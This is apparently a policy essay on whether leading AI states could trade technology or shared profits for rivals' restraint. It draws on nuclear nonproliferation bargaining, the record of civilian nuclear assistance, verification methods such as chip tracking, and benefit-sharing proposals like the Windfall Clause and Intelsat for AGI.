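In the model, a rising state could build nuclear weapons, which would reduce a declining state's influence. The two states bargain repeatedly over their disagreements. Suppose that weapons would win the rising state concessions worth 10 a year, and that building them would cost the equivalent of 2 a year. If the declining state offers 9 a year to prevent this, the rising state gets more than the 8 it would net from building weapons, and the declining state gives up less than the 10 it would concede to a nuclear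 power. Both gain because they share the 2 a year that would have been spent on weapons.

Such deals work only when building weapons is neither too expensive nor too cheap. In his chapter *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019), Spaniel shows that a state facing very high costs won't build and so gets nothing for refraining. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) explains that if weapons are too cheap, the rising state can demand so much that its rival no longer wants to pay and may attack instead. Both sides can therefore gain when building becomes somewhat more expensive.

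Inspections can make cheating harder as well as detect it. Inspectors are most likely to look in the places where a bomb is easiest to build, so a state that wants to cheat has to use worse ones. Spaniel argues that this makes the state willing to accept smaller concessions, even if inspectors never learn everything. Debs and Monteiro, replying to the same article, put more weight on information. They argue that the threat of attack will deter a secret programme if inspectors are likely enough to catch it. For AI, control over chips could make cheating harder in much the same way as inspections, by forcing a cheat to use smuggled or inferior hardware.

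Spaniel agrees with Stafford and Trager that a state will keep getting concessions only as long as it could start building again. In a talk at Stanford, Spaniel (2016) said that if a state expects to lose the ability to build, its rival can't credibly promise to keep making concessions. This is why concessions break down in Stafford and Trager's model of AI competition. They can last in Spaniel's basic model because a state that could build a bomb this year can probably build one next year, whatever its rivals have invented in the meantime. In AI, rivals may advance so quickly that a state able to build a frontier model this year is hopelessly behind by next year.

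Spaniel (2019) claims in the chapter *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* that more than five times as many states could build nuclear weapons as have, and that agreements explain the difference. That gives agreements too much credit, because some capable states had no serious enemy, or feared for their trade, and would have forgone the weapons without getting anything in return. But some states did bargain over nuclear weapons. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, describes a 1975 American intelligence assessment which found that Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had all used the prospect of going nuclear to demand more military help, while Japan had used it to seek the return of Okinawa.

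Volpe thinks a state is in the strongest bargaining position when it first becomes able to produce the material for a bomb. Its threat to build one is weak before that, and others doubt its promise to stop if it has gone well past that point. This resembles the Goldilocks effect, but the cause is different. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader becomes unwilling to share its technology when the gap is large.

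Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), reach nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. They predict that states make nuclear deals early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, "but not in between", and they find support for this in the historical record. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down the early offer and keep building.

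Bas and Coe look at how close a state seems to be to a bomb, while Stafford and Trager look at how far it is behind a rival. But the warning about late deals applies to AI as well. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states that start too far apart race until one wins. Real governments, however, can reopen talks at any time, so if the leader is known to offer deals only to states close behind it, a state further back has a reason to catch up.

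### Seeing whether the follower holds back

Given nuclear inspectors' record in Iraq and North Korea, a provider might not always be able to tell whether a state was keeping its side of an AI deal. Stafford and Trager test how much this matters by removing monitoring from one side at a time.

In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's technology. It can't make much use of its findings without revealing that it has cheated, and if it causes a failure, the leader infers the cheating and ends the deal. For some parameter values, the follower would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to make a deal. For others, the follower is better off being honest, because transformative AI is probably far away or because failures are very likely or harmful. Sometimes it wouldn't cheat even if it could never be caught, since research costs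 money and it already receives the leader's discoveries.

In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries. The follower can't tell when it is owed one, so the deal has to follow a schedule, with one discovery due every set number of periods. But an unlucky leader may go so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share. The follower can't distinguish this from cheating, so the deal collapses even though neither side broke it. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can survive if discoveries are neither too rare nor too common, their benefits are moderate, and each has only a small chance of being transformative.

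So perfect monitoring isn't necessary, but these results are weaker than they may sound. In each version, only one side lacks information about the other, while real rivals would both have things to hide. The high stakes that make a leader willing to share also make secret research more tempting. Stafford and Trager expect that a real agreement would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating, and they think the hiring and spending involved would be hard to hide.

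Chips are the best place to start looking for a secret cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, but a high one, at ten times the number of chips planned for one of the EU's gigafactories. According to the paper, a facility with the power of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be difficult, though not impossible, to hide.

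Other evidence can help locate hidden AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses infrared satellite images and the records of companies that supply data centres, but warns that underwater or highly secure sites would be hard to find this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers spending and personnel. Frontier projects are expensive enough to leave a financial trail, and only hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier models or to the design and manufacture of advanced chips, so an intelligence agency could notice if a group of them disappeared from public view.

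Most of these methods are designed to find hidden buildings. A follower that accepted the leader's technology would operate large data centres openly, because it would need them to use that technology. Inspectors would have to work out whether the chips in them were serving customers or training a forbidden model, and whether researchers were developing better algorithms on modest hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for problems of this kind, some aimed at covert projects and others at known laboratories and declared chips. It ranks them by informal judgement of their costs and benefits, not by field tests.

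Monitoring may also have to improve as a deal gets older. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which both the leader and the follower stop advancing but keep adding computing power. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier if it cheated. Two years later, it would need less than six, because it would have far more computing power. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, it needs closer monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the deal is worth after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring is half as expensive.

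Those dates depend on assumed inputs and shouldn't be taken as forecasts. In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower that cheats must catch up with a leader that keeps advancing. But the follower's research speed stays the same however many chips it buys for permitted purposes. A real follower would probably get faster, which might make it tempting to break a deal that was safe to sign.

### Testing the assumptions

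Stafford and Trager's model shows that, under some conditions, rivals can make a deal on AI without anyone to enforce it and without seeing everything the other side does, though many people assume they can't. The model also shows which change would make a deal fail, such as a fall in κ from 4 to 1. It can't be used to estimate how likely a deal is between any two real states, because nobody knows their values of α or θ.

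One of the model's more important assumptions is that there are only two players. With several followers, the leader might have to share with all of them, and each would be a different distance behind. A follower might also promise restraint to the leader and then discover that a third state had made no such promise. Stafford and Trager apply their reasoning to the nuclear treaty by treating its members as two groups, but they accept that having more players adds complexity.

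Another problem is that third parties publish the weights of their AI models, while the theoretical model assumes that knowledge reaches the follower only through its own research or as a gift from the leader. If a follower can download an AI model about three months behind the best one, the leader can't get much restraint in exchange for technology older than that. It would have to offer something newer or something that nobody publishes, such as manufacturing know-how, and those are the things it has most reason to keep.

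The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A date is easier to check than a quantity of knowledge, but the leader could still leave out a technique that everything else depends on, and the follower might take a long time to notice.

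The model also assumes that the follower bears no risk of failure from technology it receives, on the grounds that the leader has already made the mistakes. That is reasonable for a design flaw the leader has found and fixed, but much less so for deliberate misuse or for a system that behaves differently in a new setting. The model also omits the possibility that shared knowledge speeds up the follower's own research, although AI models are increasingly useful for AI research. If they help enough, each transfer makes it easier for the follower to break out.

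The model also assumes that transformative AI ends the game. RAND describes one view in which rivals imitate and invest until an early lead in advanced AI wears away, and another in which the leader could entrench its position permanently. If leads wear away, winning and losing matter less, and the example with κ at 1 shows how that can remove the leader's reason to share. Winning might also be bad for the winner if it can't control what it has built. Stafford and Trager rule this out by making τ positive, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows the costs of winning to exceed the benefits, so a state may prefer to pause for its own sake.

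If a lead is permanent, a follower that accepts the deal gives up any chance of winning and takes a loss of 4 in every period after the leader succeeds. Each shared discovery brings it 0.45 per period, so it needs about nine to offset that loss, and it can expect to receive about that many before the breakthrough. A government that thought defeat would threaten its survival would probably refuse.

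The follower might accept if it expected the leader to treat it well afterwards. The model uses the same κ for both states, but a believable promise of restraint by the leader would lower only the follower's κ. In the example, if the follower's κ falls to 1 while the leader's stays at 4, the follower accepts at a gap of one and the leader is still frightened enough to share.

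## What civilian nuclear assistance did to the demand for nuclear weapons

Governments have traded nuclear technology for promises of peaceful use since the 1950s, which provides a long record for testing the fifth premise, that an offer should not hand over what the provider wants to contain. Researchers disagree about whether this help encouraged states to build nuclear weapons, in large part because they count different kinds of help.

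### How assistance entered the treaty

American nuclear assistance is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in 1953. According to *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes from NuclearPolicy101, the original hope was to draw the Soviet Union into competing over peaceful exports, so that it would not build an arsenal big enough to destroy most major American cities. Keeping smaller countries from getting the bomb became the main concern later.

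In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty in Geneva. Article III, on inspections, was blank. Several of America's European allies disliked IAEA inspections, which might expose their commercial secrets while exempting the nuclear powers' own industries. Article IV recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy but obliged nobody to help others develop it. States without nuclear weapons complained that the draft imposed many obligations on them and few on the superpowers, and Mexico proposed making assistance a duty. The revised draft of January 1968 filled in Article III and strengthened Article IV, so that parties "in a position to do so" had to help develop peaceful nuclear energy, especially in countries without nuclear weapons.

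Dane Swango, who studied the American role in designing the treaty, argues that it was not a real exchange of technology for restraint, though many people describe it that way. The drafting history gives Swango's argument some support, because the superpowers agreed on the ban before they promised any help, and they strengthened the promise to quiet objections. Article IV also specifies no amount, supplier or deadline. Countries did not have to join to get the technology, because members could sell reactors to non-members as long as inspectors could check what they sold. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), the United States did not require inspections of *all* a customer's nuclear facilities until 1978, and the main suppliers' group did not until 1992.

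An essay on the Federation of American Scientists website argues that states needed no inducement to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, the worry was accidental war and "catalytic" war, in which a small nuclear state drags in the superpowers. Preventing such wars would benefit everyone. That explains why states would want the treaty to exist, but not why any particular state would join, since it would benefit from its neighbours' restraint even if it did not join.

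The best reply to Swango is that governments may have joined the treaty for the technology, whatever its drafters intended. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) argues from case studies that the offer of nuclear technology persuaded states to join it and related agreements, and that membership then made it harder for them to build a bomb later. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined partly to get technology from Western suppliers.

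Stafford and Trager likewise credit civilian assistance with helping to restrain Egypt. But starting in the 1960s, Egypt had sought weapons-related help from the Soviet Union and then China, and both refused. Egypt may therefore have had less of a weapons option to give up than it appeared to when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The offer did much less to attract the states that most wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. The US Congress's audit office counted 114 parties to the treaty in July 1980 and listed South Africa, Israel, Spain, Brazil, India, Argentina and Pakistan among the technically advanced countries still outside it (GAO 1980). All of these except Spain appear on Miller's list of states that pursued nuclear weapons. There is little sign that technology could persuade a government with a strong interest in nuclear weapons to forgo them. It could persuade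 a government with a weak interest to commit to forgoing them, which is useful because interests change.

### What the statistical studies found

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor increased the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

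Civilian nuclear assistance can create demand for nuclear weapons by making them more tempting. A country with trained engineers and a working reactor can expect to build a bomb more cheaply, so a threat that would not have justified starting from nothing may be enough. Assistance may also create a nuclear bureaucracy that wants a weapons programme for its own reasons, as Bhabha's commission did in India.

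Brown and Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), found a similar pattern in the technical cooperation programme of the IAEA, an agency that exists partly to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Miller's summary, states that received aid with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from making reactor fuel to dealing with it after use, were more likely to seek weapons.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower and more dangerous category, "sensitive" assistance. This meant help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that could produce such material. Such plants either enrich uranium, increasing the share that can sustain a chain reaction, or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Kroenig left out ordinary reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges, and found 12 countries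 that had received sensitive assistance.

Kroenig then used hazard models, with data from 1945 to 2000, to estimate how much sensitive help changed the chance that a country without the bomb would acquire it in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other differences, sensitive help raised this chance by 711%, or about eightfold. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, it raised the chance by 338%. When Kroenig compared recipients with the most similar countries that had received no sensitive help, the estimate rose to more than 1,200%.

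These large percentages rest on three countries, China, Israel and Pakistan, which were the only recipients to acquire the bomb by 2000. Their suppliers were not trying to discourage them. France gave Israel a plutonium-producing reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. Kroenig has found that suppliers are more likely to give sensitive help to states that share an enemy with them, and a state with a dangerous enemy has a reason to want a bomb. Matching similar countries accounts for the rivalries recorded in the data, but it cannot account for how badly each government wanted the weapon. Still, working designs and fissile material very likely make a difference, and Kroenig explains in detail how. For example, Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully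 operational, which saved years of trial and error.

Miller studied power reactors, the most common large form of civilian nuclear technology. From 1954 to 2000, the chance that a country would begin pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 0.51% if it had a power reactor operating or under construction, and 0.20% if it had neither. The higher figure is based on only four cases in 780 country-years. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. After Miller controlled for this, a nuclear energy programme multiplied the odds of pursuing weapons by 1.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24. In seven of Miller's nine main models, the estimated effect of an energy programme was negative.

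Energy programmes did not clearly help states finish a bomb either. Of the nine countries that pursued weapons while they had such a programme, four succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. Classifying North Korea differently would change this to five of ten against two of seven, so the comparison is inconclusive. Miller's tests could easily miss a moderate effect, but they are better evidence against the strong claim that nuclear power usually leads to nuclear weapons.

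### Why reactors may have restrained their owners

Miller accepts that a reactor makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that nuclear energy programmes have not led to more proliferation because they draw attention to a country and make it vulnerable to political pressure.

When a country has a civilian nuclear programme, foreign firms visit the sites, inspectors check the equipment and intelligence agencies know where to look. Miller examined 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 14.8% of the time when the country had an energy programme, and 51.5% of the time when it didn't. But they overestimated it 48.1% of the time when there was an energy programme and 15.2% when there wasn't, so they were not much more accurate overall. Inspections and openness seem to have replaced underestimates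 with overestimates. That is probably the better error if the aim is to stop a bomb, though it may be worse for a government that has kept its promise not to build one.

Countries pursuing weapons were under American sanctions in 29% of the years when they had a nuclear energy programme, compared with 8.9% of the years when they didn't. Countries with energy programmes also had more to lose, because most reactors need imported fuel and a supplier can stop sending it. In 1977 most of the Taiwanese officials at one meeting favoured accepting American demands on their nuclear programme, because reactors would soon provide half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

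Sweden shows how an attractive offer can divert a weapons effort without any threat. It began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s, partly to lay the foundation for a bomb, since the reactors would produce plutonium as well as electricity. But the reactors used American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that a different type of reactor, running on enriched uranium from the United States, made more financial sense. The United States was deliberately keeping the fuel cheap to encourage this choice. The new type produced plutonium less suitable for weapons and came with American inspections. Sweden also had other reasons for giving up the bomb.

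Taiwan and Sweden were both friendly with the United States, and Miller calls such cases easy ones for the argument. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, and France used the same reactors for electricity and weapons-grade plutonium. The United States did impose sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but waived them when it had other priorities.

Hymans (2011) uses the case of Yugoslavia to argue that civil nuclear cooperation may often have *hampered* developing countries' ability to build weapons. One country cannot show how common this was, but it is a reason not to assume that every transfer of technology brings the recipient closer to a bomb.

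### Why the studies disagree

The studies look contradictory mainly if "nuclear assistance" is a single thing.

| Study | Help or technology counted | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements | Starting or completing a weapons programme | More likely |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA aid with the fuel cycle | Seeking weapons | More likely |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, weapons-grade material, enrichment and reprocessing | Acquiring weapons | Much more likely |
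| Miller | Power reactors, operating or under construction | Pursuing or acquiring weapons | No clear effect |
| Gibbons | Offers of nuclear technology | Joining the treaty and related agreements | More likely |

More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are on Miller's list of states that pursued weapons without an energy programme. The same country can therefore count as assisted in Fuhrmann's study and as having no energy programme in Miller's.

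Small amounts of help may also be riskier than large ones. A country with some trained physicists and a research reactor has gained useful knowledge but would lose little if its supplier withdrew, whereas a country that gets half its electricity from imported reactor fuel would lose a lot. Miller suggests this is why energy programmes do not show the same effect as cooperation agreements and IAEA aid.

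The direction of cause is harder to establish, because governments that already want a bomb also seek help. Pakistan began its weapons programme in early 1972, two years before it first received sensitive help. In Miller's data, only five countries had an energy programme before they began pursuing weapons, and Iran's energy programme was dormant when its pursuit of weapons began. Miller looks at whether a weapons programme begins in the year after each observation. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because governments can plan many years ahead. Researchers also cannot observe what assisted countries would have done without help.

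It seems safe to conclude that sensitive assistance helped states get the bomb, and that power reactors supplied under inspection did not make them much more likely to get it. The evidence that assistance reduced demand is weaker. It comes mostly from case studies, and in several of those the supplier's later threat to withdraw assistance seems to have mattered as much as the assistance itself.

### India's 1974 test

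India's example is hard to reconcile with the view that suppliers can safely share civilian nuclear technology. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes but did not accept international inspections. It then built its own reprocessing plant, extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and set off a nuclear explosion in May 1974. India called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive". The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India had not joined it.

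None of the assistance India received looked like help with a weapon. Kroenig's list of countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance omits India, because a research reactor doesn't count as sensitive and India built the reprocessing plant itself. A narrow definition of dangerous assistance can therefore miss a combination of imported and domestic technology that produces a weapon. The promise of peaceful use also failed, because supplier and recipient could disagree about what counted as peaceful.

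Suppliers responded by attaching conditions to equipment. According to Asterisk, a 1974 "trigger list" specified which exports required IAEA inspections, and the main exporters began meeting in London to agree on guidelines for sensitive technology. During the 1970s the United States also opposed planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller writes that it at least partly blocked each sale or got stricter inspections. Suppliers later required customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and in 2008 they exempted India from their rules, as NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation* notes.

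Some American agreements now go further. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to make its own nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation, and Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes a later agreement with Taiwan on the same terms. Such conditions are weaker when suppliers don't agree to impose them. Miller thinks the United States should not insist on this promise, because customers can buy from Russia, which doesn't require it, and Washington then loses its influence over them. Egypt, which joined the treaty partly for Western technology, now buys reactors from Russia and has not accepted the IAEA's stricter inspections.

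### Where AI assistance could stop

Nuclear suppliers can judge how close uranium is to weapons use by its enrichment, which inspectors can measure. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* explains that "highly enriched" usually means more than 20%, and that a practical warhead needs at least 80%. New ideas don't change these thresholds. The line is still imperfect, since an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, and the treaty allows members to own one. But a supplier can deliver a reactor, bring the fuel and take it away after use, as Russia does. The customer then gets electricity without an enrichment plant or a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, one of which it would need to make a bomb.

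A general-purpose AI model has no such line between its peaceful and dangerous uses. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for an engineer to fix can also find it for an attacker. A limit on the computing power used in training would at least be measurable, but it would go out of date as developers learned to get the same performance from less computing power.

A better distinction is between *using* a frontier model and being able to *build* one. Remote use is most like a reactor whose spent fuel is returned to the supplier, because the provider keeps the weights. But remote use can do more to help customers build their own model, since they can distil the provider's model or ask it for help with AI research, whereas a reactor is no help in designing an enrichment plant.

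A finished tool for one purpose, such as forecasting floods or reading medical scans, would give away even less. The provider could even hand over the weights, because they would be of little use for building a general-purpose model. Some narrow tools are themselves dangerous, including those that could help design a pathogen, so a provider would have to judge each one separately. Narrow tools would also satisfy only a government that wanted those particular services.

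Advanced chips are more like an enrichment plant because they have two uses. Quantity matters, and a shipment too small for frontier training today may be large enough later. Sharing the weights of a frontier model belongs in Kroenig's category of sensitive assistance, and so does sending experienced engineers to help a country train its own. The engineers' help may last longer, since a model goes out of date but the people they teach can train the next one.

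The nuclear record may also make assistance look more effective than it would be for AI. Miller cites data on 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing facilities but did not acquire nuclear weapons. Fifteen of them had nuclear energy programmes. Those who fear nuclear war can reasonably count these countries as successes, because a country cannot use a bomb it has not built. But demand-side measures for AI are supposed to keep the ability itself, training a frontier model, from spreading, and a company that has this ability will usually want to use it.

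A provider of remote access to AI has one advantage over Canada, because it can add conditions later or cut the customer off. Canada could not take back a reactor already built in India.

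## Sharing the wealth and ownership of advanced AI

A provider that is wary of handing over chips, weights or engineers can instead offer money, shares in the companies that build frontier AI, or part-ownership of a joint project to build it. Receiving money doesn't give a country the skills to train a model, so these offers avoid much of the risk that came with civilian nuclear assistance. It is less clear whether they would persuade a government that wants its own frontier AI.

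### What countries could share, and why

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. A country or company could share the resources that go into AI (such as computing power and data), the use of finished systems, or the financial proceeds. The proceeds could come from companies' profits, taxes on those profits, or a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends.

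People call for benefit sharing for different reasons. Some want poorer countries to grow faster. Others want those countries to develop and regulate AI for themselves, which, if taken far enough, would mean more states building frontier AI. A leading state may also share benefits to win allies, to get other countries to adopt safety standards, or to make them less likely to race.

The argument about racing is the one relevant to demand. A state may race mainly because it fears what will happen if it loses. If the leader has credibly promised to share its gains, losing is less harmful, and the state may do better to save its money and take its share. Dennis and colleagues cite Michel Justen for this idea, sometimes called strategic benefit sharing because the leader gives to get something in return. Stafford and Trager's model supports it, as long as the leader still fears a race enough to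 offer a deal.

### Pledging extreme profits

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits is in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The plan requires no government action. A company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company that made $5 trillion in 2060, when the paper projects gross world product to be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, or nearly a tenth of its profits. Promising early has a low expected cost, because any one company is unlikely ever to earn that much.

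The clause could still reduce racing between companies. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add it to an earlier model of an AI race, in which each firm has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a firm down, so the winner is the firm with the highest capability minus care. The winner's level of care is also the chance that the world avoids disaster. A runner-up can always overtake by being less careful, so the leader can be careful only up to the point where the runner-up would be tempted to do that. If the firms know one another's capabilities, this point is

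Δ / e

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and e, or "enmity", is how bad it is for a firm to see a rival win. Enmity runs from 0, when a rival's victory is as good as the firm's own, to 1, when it is as bad as a disaster. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can afford to be fully careful.

Suppose the advantage is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. The winner's level of care is then 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Now suppose every firm has pledged half the prize to good causes, and each firm's enmity toward those causes is only 0.2. Losing is less bad, because half the prize still goes to causes the loser quite likes. Effective enmity falls to about 0.44 and the chance of disaster to 55%. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate how a pledge can reduce the danger and that even a large one may leave much of it.

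The pledge in this model takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the winner then has to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that the winner could use accounting tricks to avoid paying, or simply refuse. Bova and colleagues add that a company with such profits may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. OpenAI's history isn't encouraging either. It initially capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues note that by early 2025 it reportedly planned to abandon this arrangement to attract investors.

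A company that loses an AI race mainly loses money, so sharing the profits removes much of the loss. A government may also fear blackmail or invasion, and a share of the profits does little to ease those fears.

### Bargains that involve governments

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain between states, modelled loosely on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also made the comparison to Atoms for Peace that year.

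Other proposals go further towards joint ownership. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making a single international project the only lawful developer of advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work that people do. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave development to companies but encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The most detailed recent plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), calls its project "Intelsat for AGI" after an international satellite organisation.

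| Proposal | Who gives what | Condition | If someone breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies give part of extreme profits to good causes | None for recipients | Legal action against the company |
| Chips for Peace | The states that gain most from AI give members cash, subsidised use or computing capacity | Members regulate frontier AI and help keep it from non-members | Expulsion, and loss of frontier chips and software |
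| MAGIC | The joint project gives signatories its discoveries and, later, economic gains | Signatories ban advanced AI training outside the project | Export controls on chips and the equipment to make them |
| Open global investment | Companies sell shares to foreigners | None for basic shares; shares with more votes may require joining an AI safety framework | Lawsuits; as a last resort, governments seize data centres on their territory |
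| Intelsat for AGI | The joint project gives outside countries equity, cheap restricted use and a promise to respect their sovereignty | No unapproved training above 10^27 operations and no attacks on members | Exclusion from all AI-related trade |

Only MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI reward states for stopping the training of frontier models. Chips for Peace calls for members to regulate such training, so a country could join and still build a frontier model if it followed the safety rules. The plan might make AI safer even as more states built it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related "Secure Chips Agreement", which would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. Compliant countries would be rewarded with an exemption from this supply control.

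MAGIC's terms are the harshest. It would ban training outside the consortium above about 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the limit in Intelsat for AGI. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately do not address whether governments would agree to this.

Forethought's proposal reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally between countries and half by population. If 180 countries qualified and the project paid out $5 trillion a year, the profit in the windfall example, a country of 80 million people (1% of the world's population) would get about $3.9 billion a year, or roughly $50 a head. A country of one million would get about $1.4 billion, or $1,400 a head. This formula seems poorly suited to limiting spread, because it gives the most per person to small countries, which could not build frontier AI anyway, and the least to large ones, some of which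 might.

### A good income and no say

Sharing benefits means giving another state income or useful goods, while sharing power means giving it votes, seats or some other means of blocking a decision. A proposal can offer a lot of one and little of the other.

As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares with equal rights to profit but one, ten or a thousand votes each. If 1% of a company's shares had a thousand votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. A foreign government that owned a fifth of the company in one-vote shares, the most Bostrom suggests for any country, would be entitled to a fifth of the profits but have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely. But the government that hosts the company could still regulate it or restrict what it sells abroad, whatever the shareholders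 wanted.

In Intelsat for AGI, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they would have 67% of the votes, just enough to make major decisions without the other members. A non-member in good standing would get a share of the profits, but Forethought lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership.

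Suppose a government is deciding whether to build its own frontier AI. The programme would cost 20, has a one-in-four chance of working, and would be worth 100 if it did. On average it is worth 5 after costs, so an income worth 10 for staying out is the better deal.

The government does better to build if there is also a one-in-ten chance that the leader will one day use AI to coerce any state that has none of its own, and the victim would lose 300. Building would then leave the government 17.5 worse off on average, compared with 20 if it took the income, because a successful programme would protect it. The leader would have to offer more than 12.5 to persuade it not to build, or more than 80 if the victim would lose 3,000.

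Money can compensate a government for a modest danger, but the amount required rises quickly when the government fears for its survival. Payments from the leader in AI are also worth less than they appear, since the leader would presumably stop paying if it turned hostile.

A vote would help such a government only if it could block the hostile act. Some of the powers that Forethought proposes for the founding members might do that. Each founder could switch off the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The project would also split its encrypted model weights between the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds of the group. These arrangements would probably reassure a nervous ally more than a larger dividend would. But they are much more than most leaders would want to give away, and Forethought doesn't offer them to countries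 outside the founding group.

### Whether the offer beats a national programme

Dennis and colleagues name five difficulties with benefit sharing: it may be redundant, it may be intractable, it may increase risks, it may conflict with leading states' other aims, and those states may use it for coercion. All five bear on the premise that an offer must be worth more to a state than its own programme.

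Markets already spread many of AI's benefits, which makes some offers to share them redundant. Offering money has an advantage here, because using a free model doesn't give people a share of the profits. But while competition that makes AI cheap would benefit users everywhere, it may also leave companies without extreme profits to share, which would give a provider less to bargain with.

Voters and shareholders may not want to send large profits abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Companies also have legal duties to their shareholders, although O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would accept a windfall pledge, since judges consider a gift's expected cost at the time the company promised it. A government asked to close a programme now in return for later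 payments would have good reason to discount them.

Benefit sharing can also add to the risks it is meant to reduce. This is most obvious with computing power, but it applies to money too, since a payment large enough to persuade a country to forgo a national AI programme could also help fund one. A provider would need export controls or inspections to stop the recipient from spending the money on chips for a forbidden training run. Company shares are a little safer, provided the recipient cannot easily sell them.

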